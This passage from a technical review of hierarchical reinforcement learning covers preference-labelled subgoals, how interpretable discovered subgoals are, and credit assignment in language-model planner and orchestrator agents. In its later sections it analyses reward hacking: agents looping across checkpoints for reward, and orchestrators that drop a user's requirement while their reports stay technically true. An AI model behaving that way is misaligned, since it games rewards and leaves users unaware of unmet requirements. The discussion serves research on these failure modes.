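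People may favour subgoals close to the final goal, even if the worker can't reach them yet. MENTOR therefore limits how far away a subgoal may be. It periodically tests the worker, raises the limit if the worker usually succeeds, and lowers it if the worker usually fails. It measures distance in estimated steps, because two places on either side of a wall can be close together on a map but many steps apart.

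Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on six simulated tasks, mostly with labels generated by a script. In one experiment without labels, the agent needed an average of 3,522 training episodes to succeed every time. With ten labels every 100 episodes, or about 180 in total, it needed 1,820. With 50 labels every 25 episodes, or about 2,800 in total, it needed 1,406. Roughly fifteen times as much feedback therefore saved only another 414 episodes.

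The scripts had a considerable advantage. In five of the tasks, they preferred whichever subgoal was closer to the final goal. In the four-room maze, the goal was in a neighbouring room with no direct door, and the script used a formula that gave the correct route through the other rooms. The improvement shows that good directions help an agent learn, but a person might not be as consistent.

People labelled subgoals in two of the tasks. They disagreed with the script on 10–20% of comparisons, but the agents learned at a similar rate with either kind of label. Zhou and colleagues used only one random seed for the human labels and five for the scripted ones, so this is weak evidence that the two are interchangeable.

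*PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) uses preferences to address the problem of changing workers. It learns a reward for the manager from comparisons and replaces the rewards in the manager's old records with it. To discourage impossible subgoals, the manager's training also takes into account an estimate of how well the current worker will do. PIPER succeeded more than half the time on difficult simulated robot tasks where most of the other methods made little progress. But Singh and colleagues considered collecting human preferences impractical, so their program generated the comparisons from the environment's reward for reaching the goal.

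*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIPPER, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the choices in the preferred sequence more probable and those in the other less probable. As in PIPER, the objective also includes a term that favours subgoals the worker can reach. DIPPER did better than the other methods on three robot-arm tasks, for which every worker also had one human demonstration to imitate. Three of the other hierarchical methods beat it in an easier maze task.

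DIPPER's preferences also come from a program. It gives a sequence of subgoals one point for each subtask that leaves the agent close to the final goal, and ranks the sequence with more points higher. Singh and colleagues argue that these labels don't depend on the worker's changing behaviour. The label on an old record does stay the same, but it depends on where the agent ended up, and so on how the worker behaved at the time. If the worker failed to carry out a good sequence, the program may permanently label that sequence as the worse one. A person giving idealised feedback wouldn't make this mistake, but would introduce the mismatch that Yan and Lipton describe.

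A more basic limitation of these automatic labels is that they are calculated from the task reward, so they can't add a requirement that it leaves out. If the task reward counts only delivered parcels, PIPER and DIPPER will label a wet delivery and a dry one as equally good. Their experiments show that comparisons can train a manager, but not that people can use comparisons to tell it how they want a job done.

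### When the person also plans in subtasks

An agent can also learn what people want by watching them work. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because the agent starts with behaviour and works out a reward that would explain it. Like the Bradley–Terry model, many such methods assume that people make mistakes but usually choose the better option. These methods still need information about which options the person was considering.

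Suppose an employee knows two routes from the store to the bay, one of 12 steps and one of 15. A third route, which combines the first half of one with the second half of the other, takes 10 steps, but the employee has never thought of it. The employee takes the 12-step route on five trips in a row.

If a program models the employee as choosing among all three routes, with a penalty of 1 per step, the 12-step route has a probability of about 12% on each trip, and about one in 43,000 of being chosen five times in a row. The program will therefore search for another explanation, such as a dislike of something on the 10-step route, and the robot may learn to avoid that route unnecessarily. If the program correctly models the employee as choosing between two familiar routes, the 12-step route has a probability of 95% per trip, or 78% for all five. No hidden dislike is needed to explain the choice,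 so the robot remains free to take the shortcut.

The second program needs information about which subtasks and habits the employee uses. If it can assume any subtasks and habits, it can explain almost any behaviour. For example, a habit of walking through the water would explain a wet delivery just as well as a preference for speed would.

Even knowing a person's subtasks may not be enough to tell what they want. Suppose the employee always opens a window on the way to fetch a parcel. The employee may believe that fresh air dries the wet floor, which would make opening the window part of the delivery job. If that belief is wrong, a robot that also opens the window is repeating a mistake. Or the employee may just like fresh air, a goal that has nothing to do with the parcels. Recordings from days when the floor was wet would look the same in both cases, but watching what the employee does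 when the floor is dry would help to distinguish them.

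## Can people understand the subgoals an agent finds for itself?

When an agent finds its own subtasks, people have to work out what its subgoals are. A person might tell the warehouse robot to pursue subgoal 7 before subgoal 3, but this preference is useful only if the person's idea of each subgoal matches the condition that the worker learns to reach. Option-critic provides only behaviours that an observer has to interpret, with no such condition. Other methods provide conditions, but some methods' conditions are much easier to put into words than others.

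### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a small group of states that an agent must pass through to get from one large region to another. Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways of finding bottlenecks, most of which treat the states as points on a graph and the possible moves as lines between them. One method scores each state $v$ by its betweenness, which measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other states:

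$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those passing through $v$. Suppose a store and a bay have 50 cells each, and a single doorway joins them. Every path between the two rooms uses the doorway, so the doorway scores 2,500 for trips in each direction. A cell in the corner of a room scores far less.

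People have words for doorways, so they can easily say which one they want the robot to use. Some events are bottlenecks too. If the state includes what the robot is holding, the robot must lift a red parcel to start carrying it, and a person could ask for red and blue lifts to alternate. However, bottlenecks depend on how the states connect, not on what the designer wants. The robot can go round the wet patch, so the patch isn't a bottleneck, and these subgoals provide no way to say "stay dry". Most of these methods also need an explicit graph of the states, which is impractical for large or continuous environments.

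### Directions through the state space

Spectral methods start from the same graph but look for the directions in which random movement spreads most slowly. They calculate eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the connections between states. Each eigenvector $e$ assigns a number to every state, and the most useful ones assign similar numbers to neighbouring states. The agent then trains a worker with the pseudo-reward

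$$r(s,s') = e(s') - e(s).$$

In a corridor of four cells, the simplest version of the Laplacian has an eigenvector with the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. A worker earns 0.76 for moving from the third cell to the second and 0.54 for moving on to the first. It stops there because any further move would lose reward. With another eigenvector, whose values are 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 and 0.71, the worker goes to whichever end is nearer.

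A person could describe both subgoals in the corridor. But if the state also includes the robot's load and the remaining parcels, one number may depend on all of these, and its highest value may not correspond to anything people have a name for. Klissarov and colleagues illustrate two learned functions of this kind for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with arrows showing where the resulting options might lead. A person could watch such an option and say whether they liked the result, but would struggle to ask for it beforehand. These options are mainly meant to help the agent explore, and people don't need to understand them for that.

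### Skills that only have to differ

Some methods train a set of skills to be distinguishable from one another. The agent picks a skill $z$ at random and follows it, while a second network tries to guess the skill from the states the agent visits. A common pseudo-reward is

$$\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability that the agent picked it. With four equally likely skills, a state that makes the network 90% sure of the right one earns $\ln(0.9/0.25) = 1.28$. A state that gives no clue earns 0.

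Klissarov and colleagues point out that this kind of learning requires only that the skills be separable. Four skills might take the robot to the four corners of the warehouse, or to four neighbouring cells in one aisle. If the network can always tell them apart, both sets earn the same reward. A person can name the skills after watching them, but it may be that none does what the person wants. Retraining may also change what skill 3 does.

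Subgoals in a learned latent space are even harder to name. The manager in FeUdal Networks learns to choose directions that lead to more task reward, but each direction is a list of numbers in a space the network has learned. The same list can come to represent a different change as the network trains. People can compare the resulting behaviour but not the subgoals themselves.

HIRO's subgoals, such as "five cells east", are readable because a person chose which variables they refer to. Bagaria and colleagues argue that this choice avoids the problem of deciding what a subgoal should depend on, rather than solving it.

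### Subgoals that depend on a few features

Bagaria and colleagues' agent makes this decision itself. It creates an option when novelty jumps, and the option's subgoal refers only to the features responsible for the jump. Suppose the novelty estimate is 0.9 when the robot first lifts a red parcel, and was 0.2 shortly before, when its hand was empty. Replacing the parcel with the earlier empty hand lowers the estimate to 0.3, while replacing the robot's position with its earlier one lowers it only to 0.85. In the two simpler environments, the agent kept a feature if replacing it lowered the estimate by more than 0.1, so this subgoal would depend on what the robot is holding but not on where it is.

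One of these environments was a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, and another was a taxi task on a 10-by-10 grid. Both gave a reward only when the agent completed the whole task. The third was Montezuma's Revenge. Its images are more complicated, so a pretrained vision model divided them into parts, and the agent estimated how much each part contributed to the novelty.

In all three environments, the agent outperformed flat agents and a hierarchical agent that matched whole images, averaged over five runs. The whole-image agent beat a flat, novelty-seeking agent in the key task but did worse in the other two.

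An agent that reaches its subgoals more easily also explores more, so it may find better subgoals. To remove this advantage, Bagaria and colleagues gave both hierarchical agents the same fixed set of states from Montezuma's Revenge to turn into subgoals. Over four runs, the agent that matched whole images ended with a return of 0, while the agent that matched a few features ended with about 1,100. The gain from matching a few features therefore didn't come only from finding better subgoals.

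The researchers can also draw boxes on an image to show which parts a subgoal depends on. The table gives their interpretations of four subgoals.

| Environment | What has to match | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Key task | The agent is in a certain place and the yellow door is open | Everything else |
| Key task | The agent is in the locked room with the ball | Where the key is and whether the door is open |
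| Montezuma's Revenge | The player has entered a particular room | Lives left and score |
| Montezuma's Revenge | The player is in a certain part of the screen | The room, enemies, lives and score |

A person could easily state a preference about the first three. The fourth shows how a single image can mislead. The agent created this subgoal in one room, and an observer who saw only that image might name it after something in the room, but the player can also achieve it in rooms with different layouts. Another subgoal requires the player to pick up a key with exactly one life left. Somebody who called it "get the key" would wrongly expect it to count as achieved when the agent picked up the key with three lives left. Seeing several states that satisfy a subgoal, and several that nearly do, would help people avoid both mistakes.

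The number of subgoals is another obstacle. The agent found about 200 options in Montezuma's Revenge, and some of its subgoals depended on moving enemies, which the player can't control. Bagaria and colleagues didn't test whether people could understand the subgoals, so the only evidence that they can is the researchers' own descriptions of selected examples.

### Abstract actions inside a sequence model

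In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals inside models that had learned to predict an expert's next action. The experts visited coloured squares in a set order, either on a grid or with a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings of the experts contained no rewards and no labels for the squares they were heading to.

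The models had nevertheless learned something about the subgoals. On the grid, a simple classifier could predict which of the four possible subgoals was the current one from a model's internal activity. Its accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. The classifier gave the right answer a higher probability as the expert's movements gave more evidence of where it was going.

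The researchers then froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to adjust its internal activity. At each step, the metacontroller proposes a new code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers, and a switching value $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1. The code in use is

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}.$$

When $\beta_t$ is 0, the old code continues, and when it is 1, the new code replaces it. The metacontroller learned to improve the model's predictions of the expert's actions, with a penalty for putting too much information into the codes. During training, it could see the whole recording, including the expert's later actions.

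The metacontroller's switches lined up almost perfectly with the moments when the expert changed subgoals, but only when the researchers froze the original model. When they trained the two networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again.

Next, they trained a manager to choose the codes by reinforcement learning, with a single reward for completing a new, longer order of squares. On the grid, the new order had twelve squares, compared with six in the recordings. The manager learned to succeed at a high rate in both environments. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's choice of single actions, did not succeed within a million episodes. The original model, acting at random, had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the order.

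For a person who wants to give instructions, it matters more whether a code reliably does what its label suggests. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by collecting codes that were active when the four-legged robot happened to visit a particular square, then inserting them into other runs.

| Test | Success without the code | Success with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the blue square, starting partway through a run | 23% | 36% |
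| Go from one square to another in an order absent from training | 10% | 24% |

The codes clearly influenced where the robot went, but an instruction to go to blue still failed 64% of the time. Kobayashi and colleagues regard the improvement as significant because the codes came from noisy sampling in other layouts. More carefully chosen codes might work better. The near-perfect timing of the switches is good evidence that the metacontroller found where subtasks begin and end, but much weaker evidence that people can use its codes as commands. The researchers could check the labels only because they had built the tasks from coloured squares. In an unfamiliar task, nobody would have a list of the true subgoals to compare with the codes.

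### Subgoals in words

An agent can avoid this translation problem by using language for its subgoals from the start. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) recorded pairs of people solving tasks in a simulated 3D world, with one person typing instructions and the other carrying them out. The worker learned to imitate the second person's movements, and the researchers then froze it. The manager learned from both the first person's instructions and the task reward, and could give a new instruction every eight steps.

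The tasks involved choosing a key of the right colour to open a gate and reach an apple. The hierarchical agent learned the easy and hard versions, while a flat agent trained on the same human data learned only the easy ones. The manager needed both imitation and the task reward to learn any of the tasks in the time available.

A person could state a preference about these subgoals in the language the agent uses. Ahuja and colleagues say that freezing the worker makes the agent easier to interpret, because the two levels can't give the instructions new meanings that only they share. If the worker kept learning from the task reward, "pick up the red key" could gradually come to mean "go to the left gate" without reducing the reward.

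Freezing the worker doesn't guarantee that the manager uses words with their ordinary meanings. Suppose the worker often turns left when told to pick up a red key. If turning left helps with the task, the manager can earn reward by giving that instruction even when there is no red key. Imitating human instructions discourages this, but the task reward can still favour it. Ahuja and colleagues found that in the hard tasks the manager made more use of "Drop it" and general movement commands, possibly to correct the worker's mistakes or to look around. These instructions are easy to read, but an observer might not guess why the manager gave them.

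### When the same name covers different behaviour

A label is readable if a person can understand it, and faithful if it correctly describes what the agent will do. "Go to the bay" is readable, but it gives little information about the route. Suppose somebody approves this subgoal while the worker happens to go round the water, and later training makes it go through the water instead. The label still correctly describes where the robot ends up, but the person would no longer approve of the behaviour.

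A subgoal with a fixed end condition, like those of Bagaria and colleagues, keeps the same destination even if the agent's route to it changes. In a learned latent space, both can change. Freezing the worker keeps its response to each label the same but prevents it from improving. ORCHID shows a small version of this trade-off, since its retrained controller got better with the planners' subgoals but slightly worse with human ones.

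Preferences about subgoals therefore need checking after the worker changes, even if the subgoals keep their names. A designer who cares about the route the worker takes also has to include it in the worker's reward or in the label. For example, the label "go to the bay, staying dry" would be accurate only if the worker had learned to stay dry on the way.

### What studies with people have measured

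Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchy could make agents easier to interpret, but their examples, such as "reach the stairs", already have clear names. In a table, they rate each family of discovery methods for credit assignment, exploration and transfer, but not for interpretability. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists hierarchical policies among the ways to explain an agent's behaviour, including methods that show users a plan or the current subgoal.

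*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) provides the most relevant evidence from people. Its program watches an agent play simple video games and describes each state in words the user already knows, such as "next to the monster". Whenever this description changes, the program records a possible capability. It then tests whether the agent can get from one chosen state to another, to find out when each capability works and what it changes. One capability it identified is that a player next to a living monster can defeat it.

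People who received these descriptions answered questions about the agents' behaviour faster and more accurately than people who received descriptions of the agents' individual actions. This supports the idea that people understand agents better when behaviour is described at a higher level. But the agents followed hand-written policies or used search, so the study didn't test subgoals that a hierarchical agent had learned. The program also received the user's vocabulary in advance, and the method assumes that actions have predictable results.

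Other studies address related questions. For *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), ten people each chose two subgoals in a four-room maze and two in a pinball game. These are subgoals that people find natural, but the study didn't test whether people understand the ones an agent chooses. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (2020) also uses subgoals chosen by people, and describes them as more interpretable for that reason. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether selected examples of behaviour helped 82 people understand what agents could and couldn't do, but it didn't examine the agents' subgoals.

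Studies of whether people understand subgoals that an agent discovers for itself appear to be rare. *ReShap* (2026) uses a test that researchers could adapt. People see a game state and an interpretable version of an agent's policy, then predict the agent's next action. They also say separately how much they trust the agent, which matters because people may trust a label that misleads them. For the warehouse robot, researchers could show people a discovered subgoal and ask where the robot will stop and whether it will stay dry. Repeating the test after more training would show whether the label was still faithful.

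## How are planners and executors rewarded in language-model agents?

Many language-model agents write their subgoals in ordinary words. Whether those words describe what the agent does next depends partly on what training rewards: the subgoal, the actions that follow it, or only the final result.

### One reward for thousands of decisions

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent writes its tokens in turns, and in each turn it reads the latest observation and issues one action, such as a command or a click. Several turns may serve the same subgoal. In larger systems, an orchestrator divides the task among sub-agents, each of which may take many turns. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes eight units that can receive a reward or credit: the team, the orchestrator's decision,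 the role, the agent, the turn, the message, the tool call and the token.

Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot through commands such as "go to the store" and "lift the red parcel". If the job takes 40 turns of 250 tokens, the model writes 10,000 tokens and then receives a single outcome reward, based on the final result. GRPO, a common training method, runs the same task several times and subtracts the average reward from each run's reward. If two runs out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. Before scaling, every token in a successful run gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in a failed run gets −0.25. If a run delivers three parcels correctly and loses the fourth, even the tokens that produced the correct deliveries get −0.25.

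Such errors average out over many runs, but the number needed can be very large. If one decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, it takes about 5,000 runs with each choice before the difference is twice its standard error. Most decisions in a long task have a similarly small effect.

Sub-agents make credit assignment harder in two ways, according to Zhang. First, contributions can be very uneven. One message pointing out a flaw in the plan may rescue a run of 1,500 steps, but under uniform credit it gets the same credit as any other message. Second, when an orchestrator creates a sub-agent and the run succeeds, nobody sees whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without it.

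ArCHer, a 2024 method, trains an agent at two levels. The upper level learns the value of whole turns, and the lower level uses that value to learn which tokens to write within each turn. HICRA works within a model's written reasoning and concentrates learning on the tokens that express a plan, such as a decision to try a different approach. Neither method gives the agent a subgoal that lasts several turns.

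### A planner and an executor in one model

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same language model as planner and executor, which correspond to the manager and worker. In every turn, the model writes a decision to keep or switch the subgoal, then the current subgoal, then an action. The robot's model might switch to "fetch a red parcel" and go to the store in one turn, keep that subgoal while lifting the parcel in the next, and then switch to "take it to the bay". The subgoals work like options, except that the model can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed list.

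Nobody labels or scores the subgoals, and the agent learns from outcome rewards alone. HiPER's main innovation is how it divides the credit. It trains a second network to make two estimates: $V^{\text{high}}(s)$, the return the agent can expect when it is about to write a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$, the return it can expect while pursuing subgoal $o$. If a subgoal lasts $k$ turns and takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the planner's gain is

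$$\delta^{\text{high}} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V^{\text{high}}(s') - V^{\text{high}}(s).$$

The executor's gain from a single action is

$$\delta^{\text{low}}_t = r_t + \gamma V^{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,o),$$

where $V^{\text{next}}$ is $V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1},o)$ if the subgoal continues and $V^{\text{high}}(s_{t+1})$ if it ends. To get the advantage of an action, HiPER adds the gains of the later actions under the same subgoal, usually with decreasing weights. For a subgoal, it adds the gains of all later subgoals in the run.

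Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.5 before the model writes "fetch a red parcel", 0.55 afterwards, and 0.8 when the robot is holding the parcel. The robot then loses the parcel while pursuing its next subgoal, and the run ends with a reward of 0. With no discounting and full weights, the first action towards the red parcel has an advantage of $0.8 - 0.55 = 0.25$, so training makes it more likely. A flat method that used the final reward instead would give the same action an advantage of $0 - 0.55 = -0.55$ and make it less likely.

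The planner's choice can still receive some of the blame. With full weights, "fetch a red parcel" has an advantage of $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. If the next subgoal's gain counts for half, the advantage is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$.

HiPER also trains the decision to switch subgoals. Like option-critic, it compares the value of choosing again with the value of continuing, but its subgoals are less prone to shrink to a single step. The value of choosing again, $V^{\text{high}}$, is an average over the subgoals the model would write, so continuing with a good subgoal can have a higher value. In the experiments, the model switched more often early in training and later kept subgoals for several turns.

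Peng and colleagues prove that this way of dividing credit gives the correct training direction on average if the value estimates are exact and later gains have full weight. Under similar assumptions, the executor's advantages vary no more from run to run than those of a flat method. Learned value estimates are never exact, so the evidence that HiPER works in practice has to come from its experiments.

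### Does the gain come from the credit or the format?

The experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product matching a description. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. The best flat method, GiGPO, which also compares turns taken from the same state, reached 90.8% and 75.2%, but these figures come from its own paper rather than from the same experiments. HiPER also passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO (a standard flat method with learned value estimates) and GRPO needed about 140.

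The advantage was large on ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects, where the success rate rose from GiGPO's 79.2% to 95.5%. It was only about two percentage points on tasks that require finding an object and examining it under a lamp, though these also have several stages.

HiPER differs from the flat methods in both its output format and its division of credit. To separate the effects of the two, Peng and colleagues retrained the flat methods with the model writing subgoals in HiPER's format. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld for a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

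| Training method | Usual format | Format with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO, so those two rows give the clearest comparison. Of the 27.1 percentage points between them, 13.1 come from writing subgoals and 14.0 from dividing the credit. The subgoal format helps only after training, since it lowered the untrained model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%. It also didn't help GRPO. HiPER leads GiGPO in the same format by 4.2 points, which is modest for three runs whose results vary by a few points.

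These scores don't show whether the agent followed its subgoals. An action earns credit for raising the expected final reward, whether or not it serves the current subgoal. The robot's model could write "take the parcel to the bay, staying dry" and then drive through the water without losing any reward, whereas a feudal worker would lose its reward for disobeying the subgoal.

A designer could add a penalty for wet steps to the reward $r_t$. This would penalise both the action that entered the water and the subgoal the robot was pursuing, so the model could learn to take another route or write a different subgoal. Alternating colours would need its own reward. Each prompt includes the previous subgoal, which gives the model some record of what it has just done, but a reward for delivering four parcels would not train it to use that record.

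### An orchestrator with frozen sub-agents

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator to manage separate sub-agents, which stay frozen. In each round, the orchestrator first writes a milestone, which is a checkable intermediate objective. It then writes a plan that divides the milestone into jobs, assigns each job to a sub-agent and lists which jobs need the results of others. Jobs that don't depend on each other run at the same time. A language model summarises the results, and the orchestrator then either writes another milestone or finishes.

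One example question gives a museum's catalogue number for a portrait and asks which of the clergymen who consecrated its subject as a bishop never became pope. The orchestrator sets three milestones: identify the subject, find the clergymen who consecrated him, and determine which of them never became pope. Its plans contain nine jobs, and it assigns seven of them to the cheaper of two sub-agents.

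Three rewards score each milestone and plan. The performance reward depends on how many of the runs that follow from a decision end in a correct answer. If $k$ out of $n$ runs succeed, it is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in $n$ runs:

$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\,2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\,n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. One success in one run scores 0.83 and four in four score 0.996, because four runs are stronger evidence. No successes always score 0.5. The reward measures evidence that a decision can work more than how often it works. Four successes in eight runs already score 0.985, leaving little room above that for a decision that succeeds every time.

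The cost reward compares the number of tokens the sub-agents output after a decision with the number they output after alternatives chosen in the same situation. Tokens from the more expensive sub-agent count double, and the reward favours decisions with lower weighted totals. The completeness reward is 1 if a milestone or plan has the required format and can run, and 0 otherwise. A plan fails if, for example, two jobs each wait for the other's result. Despite its name, this reward doesn't measure whether the plan covers everything the user asked for.

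Training puts the performance, cost and completeness rewards on a common scale, then adds them with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. If all the decisions being compared have the same performance reward, the orchestrator learns only from cost and completeness.

To make the comparisons fair, Liu and colleagues branch new runs off existing ones. They start with two complete runs per task, then return to randomly chosen decisions and replay from there with new choices, which adds up to 16 more runs. A branch at a plan keeps the milestone and changes only how the sub-agents carry it out. Because branches from the same decision share a history, differences between them can't come from earlier events, although chance still affects what happens later.

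### What the orchestrator learned

The orchestrator was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7,000 tasks in mathematics, science, web research, household simulation and shopping. On seven benchmarks, it scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the best competing system, both with sub-agents of its own size and with GPT-5-mini, a stronger OpenAI model that it hadn't worked with in training. Its performance per token was 1.16 to 1.59 times that of the best competitor.

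Removing milestones lowered scores more than removing any single reward. Without milestones, the orchestrator had to plan the whole task at once, and scores fell by 6.0 points in mathematics, 5.8 in household tasks and shopping, and 3.9 in research. Removing the cost reward lowered scores by less than two points but increased token costs by 24% to 82%. Without the completeness reward, the share of plans that could run fell from 95.4% to 60.4%.

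The orchestrator also learned to send more work to its cheaper sub-agent in mathematics and research, and more to its stronger one in household tasks. But in the configuration that Liu and colleagues publish, both sub-agents run the same model, and the "stronger" one differs only in that it can read twice as much text at once. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about choosing between sub-agents with very different abilities or habits.

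### What freezing buys and costs

According to Zhang, training only the orchestrator takes the fewest resources and is the most common arrangement in practice. That judgement is based on 84 works and systems that Zhang selected, so it may not represent the whole field. Training the orchestrator and sub-agents together can make learning unstable, and giving each its own learning signal takes much more engineering.

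Freezing the sub-agents stops them from changing, so the orchestrator's old experience stays accurate. A designer can also replace the sub-agents without access to their weights. After training, Liu and colleagues added a third, larger sub-agent to the two in the pool, and scores rose on all seven benchmarks without further training.

The drawback is that the sub-agents don't improve. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 3.5% correctly by itself and 20.5% as a sub-agent under the trained orchestrator. GPT-5-mini answered 26.5% correctly by itself and 45.7% under the same orchestrator. Orchestration therefore brought the smaller model most of the way to GPT-5-mini's unaided score, but GPT-5-mini was still about 25 points ahead when both used the orchestrator.

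The two designs can be roughly compared on ALFWorld, where both used the same 7-billion-parameter base model. HiPER, which trains the model's actions, succeeded on 97.4% of tasks, while E³-ORCH with frozen sub-agents succeeded on 70.2%. Freezing may explain some of this gap, because an orchestrator's instructions can't give a sub-agent a skill it lacks. But the systems also had different training data and prompts, so freezing may not explain all of it.

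An untrained orchestrator may rarely delegate and so never discover that delegating helps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a commercial system with up to 100 sub-agents, used temporary rewards to overcome this. As Zhang describes the company's report, the orchestrator's reward was

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first term rewards success at the task, the second rewards work that sub-agents do in parallel, and the third rewards sub-agents for finishing their jobs. The company reports that it reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training so that the orchestrator couldn't keep earning reward for sub-agents it didn't need. It hasn't published the exact schedule, and Zhang warns that removing such rewards abruptly could cause the orchestrator to go back to working alone.

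Phasing out a reward makes sense when its purpose is to help the agent discover something useful, but it would be a mistake when the reward represents a requirement the user cares about in its own right. If a designer reduced the penalty for wet steps to zero, the robot would have no lasting incentive to stay dry, because the water doesn't stop it delivering parcels.

Kimi K2.5's runs reached 1,500 steps, whereas Zhang finds that most academic methods use runs of 10 to 100. E³-ORCH's runs took about 27 steps by the end of training. Its method of dividing credit may therefore work less well in the longest commercial runs, where each decision has a smaller effect on the final result.

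### How a requirement can get lost in delegation

A user's requirement about how a task is done can apply to the final result, the plan, the instruction given to a sub-agent, or the sub-agent's conduct. The table shows what each design rewards at each of these levels.

| Place | HiPER | E³-ORCH |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Success at the task | A correct answer |
| Plan | Subgoals that lead to success | Milestones and plans that lead to a correct answer, can run and cost little |
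| Instruction | No separate reward; the model reads its own subgoal | No separate reward |
| Conduct | Actions that lead to success | Sub-agents aren't trained; their token use affects the orchestrator's reward |

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator like E³-ORCH to deliver the four parcels, alternate colours and keep the loaded robot off the wet floor. With the prompts that Liu and colleagues publish, the last requirement could be lost at several points. The orchestrator has to write each milestone as one sentence without implementation details, and it might treat the wet floor as a detail. It also has to keep each job description in the plan concise. According to its prompt, the sub-agent will see only this description and the results of earlier jobs, so the orchestrator has to repeat the requirement in every job description where it applies.

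The sub-agent's prompt also includes the user's whole request, labelled as context only, and an instruction to do exactly one job and attempt nothing else. A sub-agent told to "take the red parcel to the bay" could therefore read the rule about the wet floor and reasonably conclude that following it wasn't part of the job.

If the robot drove through the water, the orchestrator might never detect this. The report could truthfully state that the robot had delivered all four parcels. The model that summarises a milestone leaves out how the sub-agents did the work unless this materially affects the answer, and the final answer also omits the internal workflow. Outside mathematics, the grader in the experiments compares the final answer with a reference answer and does not assess how the system reached it.

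The museum question shows how the cost reward could make this worse. A competing system looked up the bishop's consecration in a second source and compared the names, whereas E³-ORCH used one source and had a sub-agent check that the record was about the right person. Both reached the correct answer, and Liu and colleagues count the second search as redundant. But if the user had asked for two sources for every fact, only the competing system would have met that requirement for the consecration. The performance reward would score both plans equally, and the cost reward would favour E³-ORCH's plan.

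Even a small chance of losing a requirement adds up over repeated delegation. If we assume that the orchestrator includes the rule in 95% of its instructions and that omissions are independent, it includes the rule in all eight instructions of a task only 66% of the time. Liu and colleagues measured correct answers, token use, running time and the validity of plans, but not how often instructions leave out something the user asked for. Research on credit for individual messages is also scarce. Zhang found only one method in the collection, C3, that estimates how the result would have changed if an agent had sent a different message.

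A designer could extend the completeness check to test whether each instruction repeats the relevant requirements, but a frozen sub-agent might still ignore them. The orchestrator could learn to word the instruction better or choose a more careful sub-agent only if the designer also added a check on the sub-agent's conduct, such as a record of the robot's route.

A person watching the run could also notice the omission and correct it. Zhang points out that sub-agents make a running workflow harder for users to follow and redirect, and found no work in the collection that trains a system to make this easier.

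## What goes wrong when intermediate steps are rewarded?

Designers can use checks on a sub-agent's conduct, such as a record of a robot's route, to reward it before the task ends. But an agent rewarded for intermediate steps may earn more by repeating one of them than by finishing the task. For example, a robot rewarded each time it lifts a parcel may keep lifting the same one.

A checkpoint creates the same problem. If the designer draws a line across the warehouse corridor and gives the robot a reward of 1 each time it crosses, the robot can step back and forth across the line for the whole run instead of delivering parcels.

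### Rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward progress without creating such a loop. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which usually estimates how close the state is to the goal. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

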